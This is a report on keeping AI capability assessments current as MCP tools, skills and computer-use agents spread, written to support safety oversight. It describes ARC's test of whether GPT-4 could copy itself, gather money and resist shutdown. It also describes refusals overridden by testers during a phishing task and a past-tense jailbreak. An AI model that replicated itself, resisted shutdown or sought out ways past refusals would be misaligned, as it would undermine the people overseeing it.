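# Keeping AI Capability Assessments Current as New Tools and Integrations Appear

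## What an assessment covers and what can change after it

A capability assessment tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack or help a person make a weapon. Companies that build large models usually run these tests around the time of release, and they act on the results. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks set out capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a company fixes in advance, and the stronger safeguards the company plans to apply if a model reaches one.

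After an assessment, people use the model for months or years while others keep building software for it to work with. Results that were accurate at the time can therefore be misleading six months later, even if the model hasn't changed. Anyone responsible for noticing this, whether at the company, a government institute or a customer, needs to know exactly what the testers tested.

Suppose a household wants a language model to book a train journey. The model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it can explain how to buy a ticket but cannot buy one. To let it do so, a developer writes tools, which are functions that a model can call to read data, compute something or change something outside itself. Here one tool looks up timetables and another pays for the ticket. The developer also writes a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model a list of its tools, runs whichever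 tool the model's output names, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next step. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares models in scaffolds, defines a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic around a model. A model in a scaffold that carries out tasks of many steps is an agent.

The first booking fails because the timetable tool returns dates with the month first, so the agent asks for the wrong day. A tester corrects the format, rewrites the instructions and allows more steps, and the next booking goes through. This is elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance. The household might also set a simple capability threshold by deciding beforehand that once the agent books the right train nine times out of ten, its payment card must have a £100 limit.

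Whether "the model can book trains" is true depends on the payment tool, the date format and the number of steps, even when the model stays the same. A model's configuration is the model together with everything it runs with, including its scaffold, tools, permissions, instructions, and limits on time and computing. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of published AI evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited those capabilities. Bengio and colleagues similarly define capabilities in their glossary as what a system can do "in specific conditions".

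A model's dangerous abilities can differ widely between configurations. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts safety tests by what they let the agent do: produce text only, use a fixed set of tools, use an open set of tools that includes running code, or plan over many steps with persistent memory. A model that is safe when it can only write text may become unsafe once it has tools, because training it to avoid harmful text may not teach it to avoid harmful actions.

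Testers try to anticipate this by drawing out as much of a model's ability as they can. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines that sort an agent's failures by how easily somebody could fix them. The muddled dates would count as a spurious failure, because one small repair fixes them on every task. METR wants testers to repair all such failures or count the runs as successes. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical idea, has no obvious fix, and testers may leave it in place after a good-faith effort. Tradeoffs fall between the two, where a fix for one task may do harm on another. METR describes the scheme as informed guesswork that it has not confirmed by experiment.

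METR accepts that a "real" failure may come from the model's own limits or from an inadequate scaffold, where the right tool would take a lot of labour to build. A tester with two weeks to spend will leave the scaffold failure in the score. If someone else builds the tool the following year and releases it for free, that failure may disappear.

### GPT-4 in March 2023

The release of OpenAI's GPT-4 was an early example of how quickly a tested model's surroundings can change. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. In between, it engaged more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous uses. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, describes their work.

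The experts included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help. It put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand parts of a task to copies of itself. ARC then gave this program a rented server, a little money and an account for calling a language model, and examined whether it could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this.

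ARC could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further for the task. It also did not have the version that was about to be released to the public, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

OpenAI also had direct evidence before release that tools changed what GPT-4 could do. One of its testers connected the model to a literature search, a molecule look-up, a web search, a program that plans chemical syntheses and a tool that checks what a commercial catalogue sells. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the combination found alternative compounds that a customer could buy. OpenAI noted that the same steps could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

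On March 23, nine days after the release, OpenAI announced plugins, which let its chatbot call outside services. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack, Wolfram and Zapier, made the first plugins, and OpenAI added its own web browser and Python interpreter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* announcement explains that the software listed the enabled plugins in the text shown to the model, with instructions for using each. OpenAI first gave access to a small group from a waiting list. It had found in safety tests that, without safeguards, the plugins could send fraudulent email or bypass safety restrictions. The announcement does not mention repeating ARC's test.

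On March 30 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free scaffold that took a goal in ordinary language, broke it into smaller tasks and worked through them with web browsing and file management. Anyone with paid access to OpenAI's models could run it.

ARC's earlier conclusion held up, and the best evidence for this is ARC Evals' own follow-up. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents, two of them on the released GPT-4, and gave each agent one run at each of 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack on a consenting student. The best agent completed four tasks, all among the easier ones, and the team judged all four agents far from able to replicate on their own. Auto-GPT was also less new than it looked, since the loop ARC used before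 GPT-4's release already had code execution and delegation.

But Kinniment and colleagues had to run new tests to find this out, and they did not test everything. Their agents did not use the versions of GPT-4 that supported plugins, and the researchers thought it plausible that those versions could be used to build more capable agents. They stated that their results covered the specific agents they had made and set no upper limit on the risk from the model. They listed better scaffolds and custom tools or plugins among the developments that could produce a more dangerous agent from the same model.

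### Four reasons a result goes out of date

New tools and scaffolds are one cause of ageing. Three others often travel with them, and each calls for a different check.

Further training changes the model itself. Kinniment and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4 and the released version in nearly the same scaffold. OpenAI had trained the released version to be more helpful and less harmful, without aiming to improve self-replication, and it completed a few more of the tasks. It could also take in longer texts, so the training may not explain all of the improvement. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and train it further, and the developer may never find out.

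Safeguards can also weaken. A developer may have judged a model safe because it refused dangerous requests, and then somebody finds a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the refusals. Bengio and colleagues mention that researchers did this by putting harmful requests into the past tense. A later jailbreak doesn't undermine an assessment that measured the model's ability with refusals bypassed. In the phishing test, the model refused ten times, about 6% of the agent's actions, and each time a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue.

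The world around the agent changes too. When OpenAI's chemistry tester tried to order one of the compounds, the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, yet the parcel arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew of the tester's university post or had made a mistake. The same agent with the same tools becomes less dangerous if suppliers tighten that check and more dangerous if they drop it.

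This report is about new tools and scaffolds around an unchanged model. A developer knows when it has retrained its own model, and it usually gives the new version a new name. No one is required to tell the developer when a volunteer publishes a connector to laboratory software, and the model's name stays the same. Bengio and colleagues make the broader point that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will later fail. A model and its tools can also change together, as they did when OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 that supported plugins, so anyone investigating a new tool should also check whether the model is still the one that was tested.

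### Recording the configuration

Checking an assessment later requires a written record of what the testers ran, and few evaluators keep a full one. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Of the papers whose full text they could examine, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% reported whether that feature was on. Most of these papers don't test for dangerous abilities, and a developer's safety team may keep better records.

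No settled form exists either. The US standards agency NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It gives guidance on elicitation experiments and on tracking results, but covers only tests that software can grade. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. The following fields matter most for keeping an assessment current.

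The model snapshot is the exact version, including whether reasoning was on. "GPT-4" would not do, since the early and released versions performed differently.

The scaffold needs a version number as well, and keeping a copy of its code is better still. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses its own fixed scaffold because commercial agent products change between releases, and nobody can reproduce a product's earlier score after an update. Models can also become unavailable. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, so an outsider who doubts the 2023 results can consult only the written account.

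An assessment record should list tools, permissions and internet access separately. OpenAI's browser plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its Python interpreter had no internet connection. A single entry for "browser and code" would omit both limits, and a later product without them would appear to have the same capabilities.

The token and time budget limits how much text the model may process, measured in tokens (short pieces of words), and how long it may run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites work in which the scores of cyberattack agents rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens used, over several such increases. A score at one budget therefore doesn't show how an agent would perform at another. Time limits also distort scores, because an agent that is only slightly faster can finish many more tasks before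 the cut-off.

The number of attempts per task matters because an attacker may be able to retry freely. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds one time in five therefore has a 67% chance of at least one success in five tries and an 89% chance in ten.

The number of people who worked on elicitation and the number of days they spent give a reader some idea of how much improvement the testers left for others to find. The assessment date shows which outside products existed at the time.

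These entries describe the past, so no later event can make them false, but one could falsify the belief that users will have nothing better than the testers had. The record therefore also needs to state that belief for each entry. Kinniment and colleagues give an example of such a statement when they write that, without access to fine-tuning, casual users of these versions of GPT-4 or Claude were highly unlikely to come close to autonomous replication. The claim would no longer apply if the developer opened fine-tuning to the public, and it never covered determined experts. METR likewise asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggests that a second team later try to do so.

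### An invented record

A hypothetical developer wants to know whether its model, Example-4, can break into a small office network without human help. It builds 20 tasks on simulated networks and sets the threshold at 10 solved tasks. The agent solves 3. The table lists the configuration that produced this result, the matching assumptions, and events that would contradict them.

| Field | What the testers used | What they assumed about users | Event that contradicts the assumption |
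|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Example-4 of March 3, 2026, reasoning on | Users get this snapshot and cannot fine-tune it | The developer replaces the snapshot or offers fine-tuning |
| Scaffold version | In-house loop 2.1, one agent with a notes file | Public scaffolds do no better on long tasks | A start-up releases a scaffold that divides work among ten copies of the model |
| Tools | Command line, Python, text browser | No ready-made link to network-scanning software exists | A volunteer publishes one |
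| Permissions | Run code on one machine; submit no forms | Users approve each outside action by hand | A desktop product lets agents act without approval |
| Internet access | Saved pages only | Live pages would add little | Researchers post attack code for software used in the tasks |
| Token and time budget | 2 million tokens and four hours per attempt | Few attackers would pay for more | The price per token falls by nine-tenths |
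| Attempts per task | Five, with one success enough | Defenders would notice more tries than that | A new tool lets attackers rehearse on a copy of the target |
| Elicitation | Two engineers for eight working days | No outsider has an easy way to do much better | A user posts instructions that triple the number of tasks solved |
| Safeguards | Testers overrode every refusal | Nothing: the result does not rely on refusals | None; a new jailbreak leaves the result standing |
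| Date | March 16 to 27, 2026 | Products available by March 27 represent what users have | A more capable product comes out later |

Suppose the volunteer publishes the scanning link in June. The score of 3 out of 20 still applies to agents without a scanner, but nobody yet knows the score with one. The developer can at least say which line no longer holds and what a new test must include. If the price of tokens then falls by 90% in August, an attacker can buy 20 million tokens for what 2 million used to cost, and the budget line no longer holds either. The two changes may reinforce each other, since a scanner produces long output that a small budget would have cut short.

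A jailbreak reported in the news in September doesn't require changing this record, though it may well require action on the safeguards. A new snapshot in October is the most serious of these events, because the whole record then describes a different model from the one on sale.

If the testers had written only "tested with standard agent tools", the June event would have been hard to judge. Colleagues could disagree about whether a scanner is a standard tool, and they could not settle it from the record.

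## Tracking new tools: protocols, plugins and skills

In the invented record, the volunteer who published a scanning link did not need the developer's permission and may never have heard of Example-4. Many agent products accept tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and anyone can write a tool that follows it. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, credits the protocol to two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, and dates its release to November 2024. To keep an assessment current, somebody has to know which tools have appeared since the test and pick out the few that matter.

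### How a model receives a tool it has never seen

MCP divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, and it passes text to and from the language model. A server is a program, often a small one, that offers one or more tools. The host runs one client for each server, and the client carries messages between the two. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the project's own introduction, uses a weather server as its example. The exchange runs as follows:

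1. The client sends the server a request named `tools/list`.
2. The server returns a list of its tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. One of them, `weather_current`, takes a location and a choice of units.
3. The host combines the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the model along with the user's question.
4. If the user has asked about San Francisco, the model writes out a call that names `weather_current` and fills in the inputs.
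5. The host intercepts the call, and the client forwards it to the server as a `tools/call` request.
6. The server returns a line of text giving 68°F and partly cloudy skies. The host adds this to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

The model does not need to have seen this weather tool in training. It needs a general ability to read a tool's description and write a correctly formatted call, and it receives the tool's details as text while running. OpenAI's plugins worked similarly in 2023, but OpenAI decided which plugins its chatbot could use, whereas with MCP the person who runs the host decides. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists among its design principles that servers and clients "evolve independently". A tool from 2026 can therefore work with a model from 2025, as long as the host still supports the protocol.

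A server's list of tools can also change after a user connects to it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server may add or remove tools and should notify clients that have asked to be told. It may also show users different tools depending on their permissions, so a tester with a basic account may see fewer tools than a paying customer. *Tools* recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

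The Model Context Protocol has let clients list and call tools since its first version (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The version of July 28, 2026 made larger changes to other parts of the protocol. According to the release notes, it removed the opening exchange between client and server, so each request stands alone and any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This makes it easier to run one server for many users.

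### Who controls plugins, connectors and skills

Not every tool reaches a model through a public MCP server. Many users first encounter tools as connectors, links to outside services that an AI company lists in its own product. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 950 MCP servers in the connector directory for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. An organisation's administrator can authorise a connector for all staff at once.

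A skill is a packaged set of instructions and files that shows an agent how to do a kind of task. Its main file, SKILL.md, explains the procedure in ordinary language and often comes with scripts and templates. The agent loads the package when a task needs it. Anthropic released the format in late 2025.

Some companies now publish a skill where they would once have built an MCP server, so a count of MCP servers would miss these tools. *@skills* (2026) lists official collections from Amazon's cloud division (138 skills), Google (92) and the search company Elastic (70), among others. A company can write one command-line program and one skill that explains it, and any agent that can run commands can use the program.

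| Kind of tool | Who writes it | Who decides whether an agent can use it | What the model's developer can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plugin, 2023 | Outside companies and OpenAI | OpenAI, then the user | The plugin itself |
| Connector | Usually the company behind the service | The AI company, then a user or administrator | The listing in its own product |
| Public MCP server | Anyone | Whoever runs the host | Nothing, unless it also lists the server |
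| Skill | Anyone | Whoever runs the agent | Skills in its own collection |

Skill marketplaces have some control over what they list. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a security study of 6,309 listings on two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, notes that they screen publications differently. But *Context Matters* (2026) found that most skills are files on the code-sharing site GitHub and that marketplaces mainly help people find them. Removing a listing can therefore leave the skill itself online.

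How much a skill adds depends on the model. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) presents SkillAudit, a system that reads a skill and writes three tasks to suit it. An agent then attempts each task with and without the skill, under otherwise identical conditions, and the difference in pass rates measures the skill's contribution. In tests of 226 highly ranked skills with six combinations of agent and model, stronger models gained less. Older models, whose assessments are also likely to be older, may therefore gain more from a new skill. SkillAudit's tasks target things the agent cannot already do, so the measured gains probably exceed those in ordinary work.

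SkillAudit also rated more than 7% of the skills as risky. It looks for threats to the person installing the skill, such as hidden instructions or data theft. A well-made skill that teaches an agent to attack someone else's network might get a good rating, so a marketplace's safety label can't replace a check against the capability threshold.

### How fast the supply is growing

The most detailed study of MCP tools is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests AI. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's mark of approval), then added entries from the Smithery registry and two popular lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help remove pages that only described or linked to servers, and dropped servers without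 clearly defined tools. The final set had 19,388 servers and 177,436 tools.

The same model sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. To check the sorting, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled a sample of 100 without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download figures from npm and PyPI, public libraries from which programmers install software.

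The number of public tools rose from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, a factor of 36 in 13 months. If growth was steady, the doubling time was

13 × ln 2 / ln(177,000 / 4,888) ≈ 2.5 months.

Monthly downloads grew even faster, from 80,000 to 14 million. Action tools went from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because people installed more tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer. The share of newly published servers that showed signs of help from an AI coding agent in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The real share may be higher, because Stein counted only help that left traces, such as an agent credited as co-author.

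The 65% figure is less certain than the growth in tools. The download data record only server installations, so Stein had to assume that each installation used every tool on the server once. Just 13 servers accounted for 79% of the npm downloads, so a few wrong labels could change the result noticeably.

The doubling time also has two biases, which partly offset each other. Stein dated each tool by when its server first appeared, but read the descriptions of older servers in October 2025. Tools that those servers added later therefore count as early ones, which makes growth look slower than it was. Servers deleted before the count are missing, which makes growth look faster.

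More recent counts cover different populations. Bloomberry (2026) counted only servers that companies run for outside users. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) counted every server in the official MCP registry on two dates.

| What the source counted | First count | Second count | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools (Stein) | 4,888 in January 2025 | 177,000 in February 2026 | 2.5 months |
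| Company-run servers (Bloomberry) | 425 in August 2025 | 1,412 in February 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Servers in the official registry (Afsar) | 16,548 on July 14, 2026 | 24,135 on August 22, 2026 | 2.4 months |

Afsar warns that two counts 39 days apart cannot establish a trend. The official registry's earliest entries date only from September 2025, and Stein described it in February 2026 as about a tenth of Smithery's size, so some of its growth probably came from existing servers that registered late. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, independently collected 21,643 servers from it in August, which fits Afsar's figures. Rapid growth clearly continued into the summer of 2026, but the exact rate is uncertain.

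Even the total number of skills is unclear. *Agent Skills* (2026) found 40,285 on a single marketplace on February 5, 2026. *Context Matters* collected 238,180 different skills from several marketplaces by March. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports 2,014,000, but it removed duplicates only within each type of source, so a skill on both GitHub and a marketplace counts twice. Of those packages, 767,430 could still be downloaded. The counts differ mostly because they cover different sources and handle duplicates differently, so dividing one by another would not give a growth rate.

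### How much warning a public registry gives

On December 5, 2024, a developer with no official connection to Google published an MCP server for Google Calendar on GitHub. Anthropic added a built-in calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. Anyone watching GitHub could have known that chatbots could be given access to calendars four months before Anthropic's release and eight months before OpenAI's. Stein gives a similar example involving the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A payment tool appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and the official version followed in April.

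This is useful notice of when a tool will reach ordinary users, but a skilled person could have used the calendar server the day it came out. If an assessment is concerned with a small number of capable attackers, the registry provides no advance warning, and the configuration changed the day the server was published. Stein also chose these cases after the tools had succeeded. Nobody has worked out what share of unofficial servers later become built-in features, so a new one is weak evidence that a built-in version will follow.

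### A procedure for watching

An assessor can begin with the official Model Context Protocol registry, using a program to fetch its list of servers page by page as the protocol's instructions describe. The assessor also needs to check GitHub and the developer's own connector directory separately, along with several skill marketplaces. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that only 6.3% of about 11,500 software-engineering skills overlapped across the four marketplaces it examined. Changes to the protocol are easier to follow because its maintainers plan a release every six months and have set the next two for March 30 and September 28, 2027.

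The amount of work depends heavily on the danger being assessed. In Afsar's data, the official registry grew by about 195 servers a day after removals, or 1,365 a week. In Stein's collection, 68% of servers were for software and other information technology and 7% were for science. If the same shares apply, an assessor concerned with cyberattacks would have about 930 new servers to review each week, and one concerned with biology about 95. A person could skim the biology list in a day, but the cyberattack list needs a language model to sort it first. Stein's checkers agreed with a model's choice of subject for only 78% of servers, so someone should regularly read a sample of what the model rejects.

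The next step is to sort tools by what they let a model do. Stein's groups are a reasonable start, with useful subdivisions taken from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Action tools, for example, include tools that log in to accounts, run code, operate other software, control physical equipment, contact people or direct other agents.

A finer scale helps when tracking a specific danger. For payments, Stein separated tools that only display information from those that request a payment, pay through another company or pay directly. The number of servers that could carry out payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A similar scale for network attacks might run from tools that describe known weaknesses, through tools that look for them on a live network, to tools that exploit them.

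Watching only action tools would be a mistake. The five tools that OpenAI's chemistry tester connected to GPT-4 are all perception or reasoning tools in Stein's scheme, but together they were enough for OpenAI to warn about dangerous compounds.

The assessor should then compare each remaining tool with the assumptions in the assessment record. When a tool contradicts one, as the scanning link did for Example-4, the assessor notes the date and version and passes the tool to the testers. The assessor can ignore tools that repeat what the testers already gave the model, such as another way to run Python, and tools with no plausible connection to the threshold, such as a music player.

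Many published servers do not work. Afsar picked 400 npm-installed servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once.

| Result | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and answered | 195 | 48.8% |
| Did not complete the connection | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed a password or key | 53 | 13.3% |
| Software no longer available | 2 | 0.5% |

An assessor can put a broken server aside if working ones do the same job. A broken server that is the only one of its kind deserves a closer look, since an attacker could repair it, perhaps with an AI coding agent. Afsar describes a project, MCPZoo, in which researchers used AI agents to repair servers and got 37,288 of 64,611 working well enough to run and study. Servers that need a password should also stay on the list, because some users will have one.

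Low popularity is a poor reason to ignore a tool, because a single attacker needs only one working copy. About half of the servers whose code Kraishan scanned had no stars on GitHub, and Stein's search would have left them out, which makes sense for a study of what people commonly use.

Lastly, the assessor should keep a short list of existing servers that matter to the threshold, fetch their tool lists regularly, and save each `tools/list` response to compare this week's version with last week's. The official registry can't be used for this because it doesn't store tool definitions.

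### What the counts miss

These figures exclude private tools. A company can connect an agent to its own databases and machines without publishing anything, and Anthropic now offers a way to connect Claude to MCP servers inside a private network. Stein therefore treats the public count as a lower bound. This gap matters most to an assessor when the danger comes from a well-funded organisation or an insider, who can build tools or already has access to them. Public registries are more informative about what amateurs can get.

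Other errors make the supply of tools look larger than it is. Duplicates are hard to remove because two programmers can describe the same function in different words. Afsar compared the wording of 2,766 tools and found no close matches between different authors, but cites an earlier study of source code that found widespread copying. Both findings can be right if people copy a program and rewrite its description. A hundred new scanning tools may therefore give a model only one new ability, so the doubling time for the number of tools doesn't apply to capabilities.

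Downloads do not measure use either. Someone may install a server and never call it, or an automated system may reinstall the server every time it sets up a new machine. People can also use a server without downloading it if it runs on somebody else's computer. Between July and August 2026, servers available only this way grew from 42.6% to 49.7% of the official registry and overtook those that users install themselves. Stein's download figures leave out these hosted-only servers.

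A simple count of servers misses changes to existing ones. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or internet address, and 40.6% had done so without changing any identifier. The 51.1% amounts to about 21% of all servers in the registry. In 370 cases, the server kept its name but its address moved to a different host. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but a user who had already connected would receive no notice.

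Many of these edits will not affect what a model can do, since a new description may only correct the spelling. A more serious problem for an assessor is that the operator of a hosted server can rewrite the program behind a tool without changing its listing, so even a saved tool list will not reveal the change. The only way to notice is to call the tool with the same inputs from time to time and compare the results. Skills change too, and *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that skill authors mostly refine and extend their skills, with less attention to verification and security.

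Rechecking only the servers that have changed most in the past would save effort but miss most changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the official registry for 89 days and found that rechecking the 5% of servers ranked highest by past changes caught about 10% of those whose descriptions changed in a later period. Roughly half of the changes were on new servers, which had no history to rank. Choosing servers by how much they could affect the threshold is better.

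Agents can also write their own tools. An agent that can run code can write a small program, use it for one task and delete it, and no registry will list it. According to Stein, AI help makes tools easier to publish, so the number of public tools may rise. But if agents can reliably make the tools they need on the spot, people will have less reason to publish them, and Stein concludes that monitoring public tools would then stop being useful.

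Example-4 already had a command line and Python, so it could have written its own scanner during the test. The testers should be able to tell from their logs whether it tried. If it tried and failed, a published scanner could let it solve tasks it could not solve before. If it succeeded but used half of its token budget, a published scanner would leave those tokens for the rest of the task. If it wrote a good scanner quickly every time, the volunteer's version probably adds little, and the assessor can give it a low priority.

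A model can also benefit from tools that other models write. A newer model with stronger coding skills can write a scanner that Example-4 then uses, and the high share of new servers built with AI help suggests that such transfers are already common. An assessment of an older model can therefore go out of date because other models improve, even if nobody sets out to improve the older one.

An agent that can only write code cannot give itself an account with a supplier, a licence for a restricted database or a robot arm. The services that provide these have owners who decide whom to admit, and most have to advertise to find customers. As agents get better at programming, these services will be easier to track than software, and an assessor with limited time should give them high priority.

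## Accounting for models that operate a computer directly

Some agents can do a task without a tool built for it. In computer use, a model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through a web browser. The household that wanted train tickets would no longer need a timetable tool or a payment tool, because the agent could fill in the usual booking form on the railway's website. Computer-use tools drove much of the growth in action-tool downloads.

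### How the loop works

A scaffold for computer use repeats a short cycle:

1. The scaffold captures the current screen and passes it to the model, along with the goal and a summary of earlier steps.
2. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and names one action, such as a click at a particular point.
3. The scaffold carries out that action on the machine.
4. The screen changes and the cycle starts again, until the model ends the task or uses up its allowance of steps.

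The list of possible actions is short. *OSWORLD-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives 11 for OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use: four kinds of click, moving the mouse, dragging, scrolling, pressing keys, typing text, waiting and ending the task.

The model can receive the screen as a screenshot or as text. A browser stores each page as a tree of headings, buttons and form fields, and desktop programs often provide a similar tree for blind users' screen readers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tree can show what an element is for when the screenshot doesn't, while the screenshot keeps visual relationships that the tree leaves out. A model that reads images badly may do much better with the tree, so an assessment record should state which one the testers used.

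Working through the screen is slower than calling a tool. Installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes an agent at least four steps with the mouse and keyboard, but only one with a suitable MCP tool. However, an agent can work through the screen without anyone having to write a tool for it.

### Why a list of tools no longer sets the limit

A model that can use a mouse and keyboard has access to every program on the machine and every website the browser can open, whereas a calendar tool gives it access only to calendars. If a supplier puts an order form online tomorrow, an agent can try it the same day, and no registry of MCP servers will show the change. The set of programs on the machine can also grow, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, describes the model installing and testing software by itself.

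Agents with a command line could already run any program that accepts typed commands. Computer use also lets them operate software and websites built only for people, such as a customer portal with no programming interface or a design program that works through menus.

The agent's limits are then the machine's accounts and permissions, whether a person must approve its actions, and its own skill. Dong and colleagues distinguish operating a crowded professional interface from doing the professional's job, since a click that looks right can change the wrong object and spoil later work. Computer use therefore doesn't make a model dangerous by itself, but a tester can no longer call a model safe just because nobody has written the tool it would need.

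### From 2024 to the current scores

The research group XLANG Lab released the OSWorld test in April 2024. Its tasks are small jobs in real programs, such as turning on the "Do Not Track" setting in Chrome. The score depends only on the state of the machine at the end, however the agent got there, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. About 8% of the 361 tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent should report that they can't be done.

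The early scores are out of date. Steel.dev's table of published results lists 12.24% for the best model in the original study and 72.36% for people. Anthropic offered computer use with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, and that model scored 14.9% from screenshots alone, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached 72.5% by early 2026. Computer use also went from an experimental extra to a main selling point. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that computer use was "a particularly important part of what's new", according to Fortune (2026).

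XLANG Lab revised the test twice. OSWorld-Verified (July 2025) repaired faulty tasks. OSWorld 2.0 (June 2026) is a separate and much harder test of 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, reading receipts, checking bank and email records, and reacting to a new email that arrives halfway through. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) found in *OSWORLD 2.0* that the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, finished only 20.6% of these jobs within 500 steps, although it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

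The 20.6% figure is also already out of date. The results below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Test | What the score counts | System | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, any method | Finished tasks | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | August 2026 |
| OSWorld-Verified, screen control only, 100 steps | Finished tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | August 2026 |
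| OSWorld 2.0 | Finished tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | Second half of 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Checkpoints passed | Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | Second half of 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.1, tasks that need no internet | Checkpoints passed | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | Late 2026 |

These rows do not form a single trend. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline tasks of version 2.0, and Anthropic reported 79.5% for it on those of version 2.1. Someone who missed the version numbers would see a seven-point improvement under the same model name.

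The difference between finished tasks and checkpoints matters more for a capability assessment. Each OSWorld 2.0 job has about 27 checkpoints. If Opus 5 had an independent 77.7% chance of passing each one, it would finish about one job in a thousand (0.777^27 ≈ 0.001). It actually finished 44%, so its errors must cluster in certain jobs. An average score may not show this clustering, so a tester should look at which dangerous tasks the agent finished. The checkpoint score is still useful when a person could take over a half-finished job.

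Automatic scoring also records some successes as failures. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed, 57 of them from OSWorld. In eight of the OSWorld runs (14%), the agent had completed the task in a way the checking program did not accept. Two more had tasks that were impossible on the machine supplied, such as reading the battery level of a computer with no battery data. Dong and colleagues did not review any recorded successes, so they could not tell how many of those were actually failures.

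In a safety test, missing a success is the more serious mistake. Example-4, an invented model, was recorded as solving 3 of its 20 tasks. If its checking program missed successes at the OSWorld rate, about two of the 17 recorded failures were really successes, and the score should have been about 5. That is still below the threshold of 10, but by about 5 tasks rather than 7.

### The same models with and without tools

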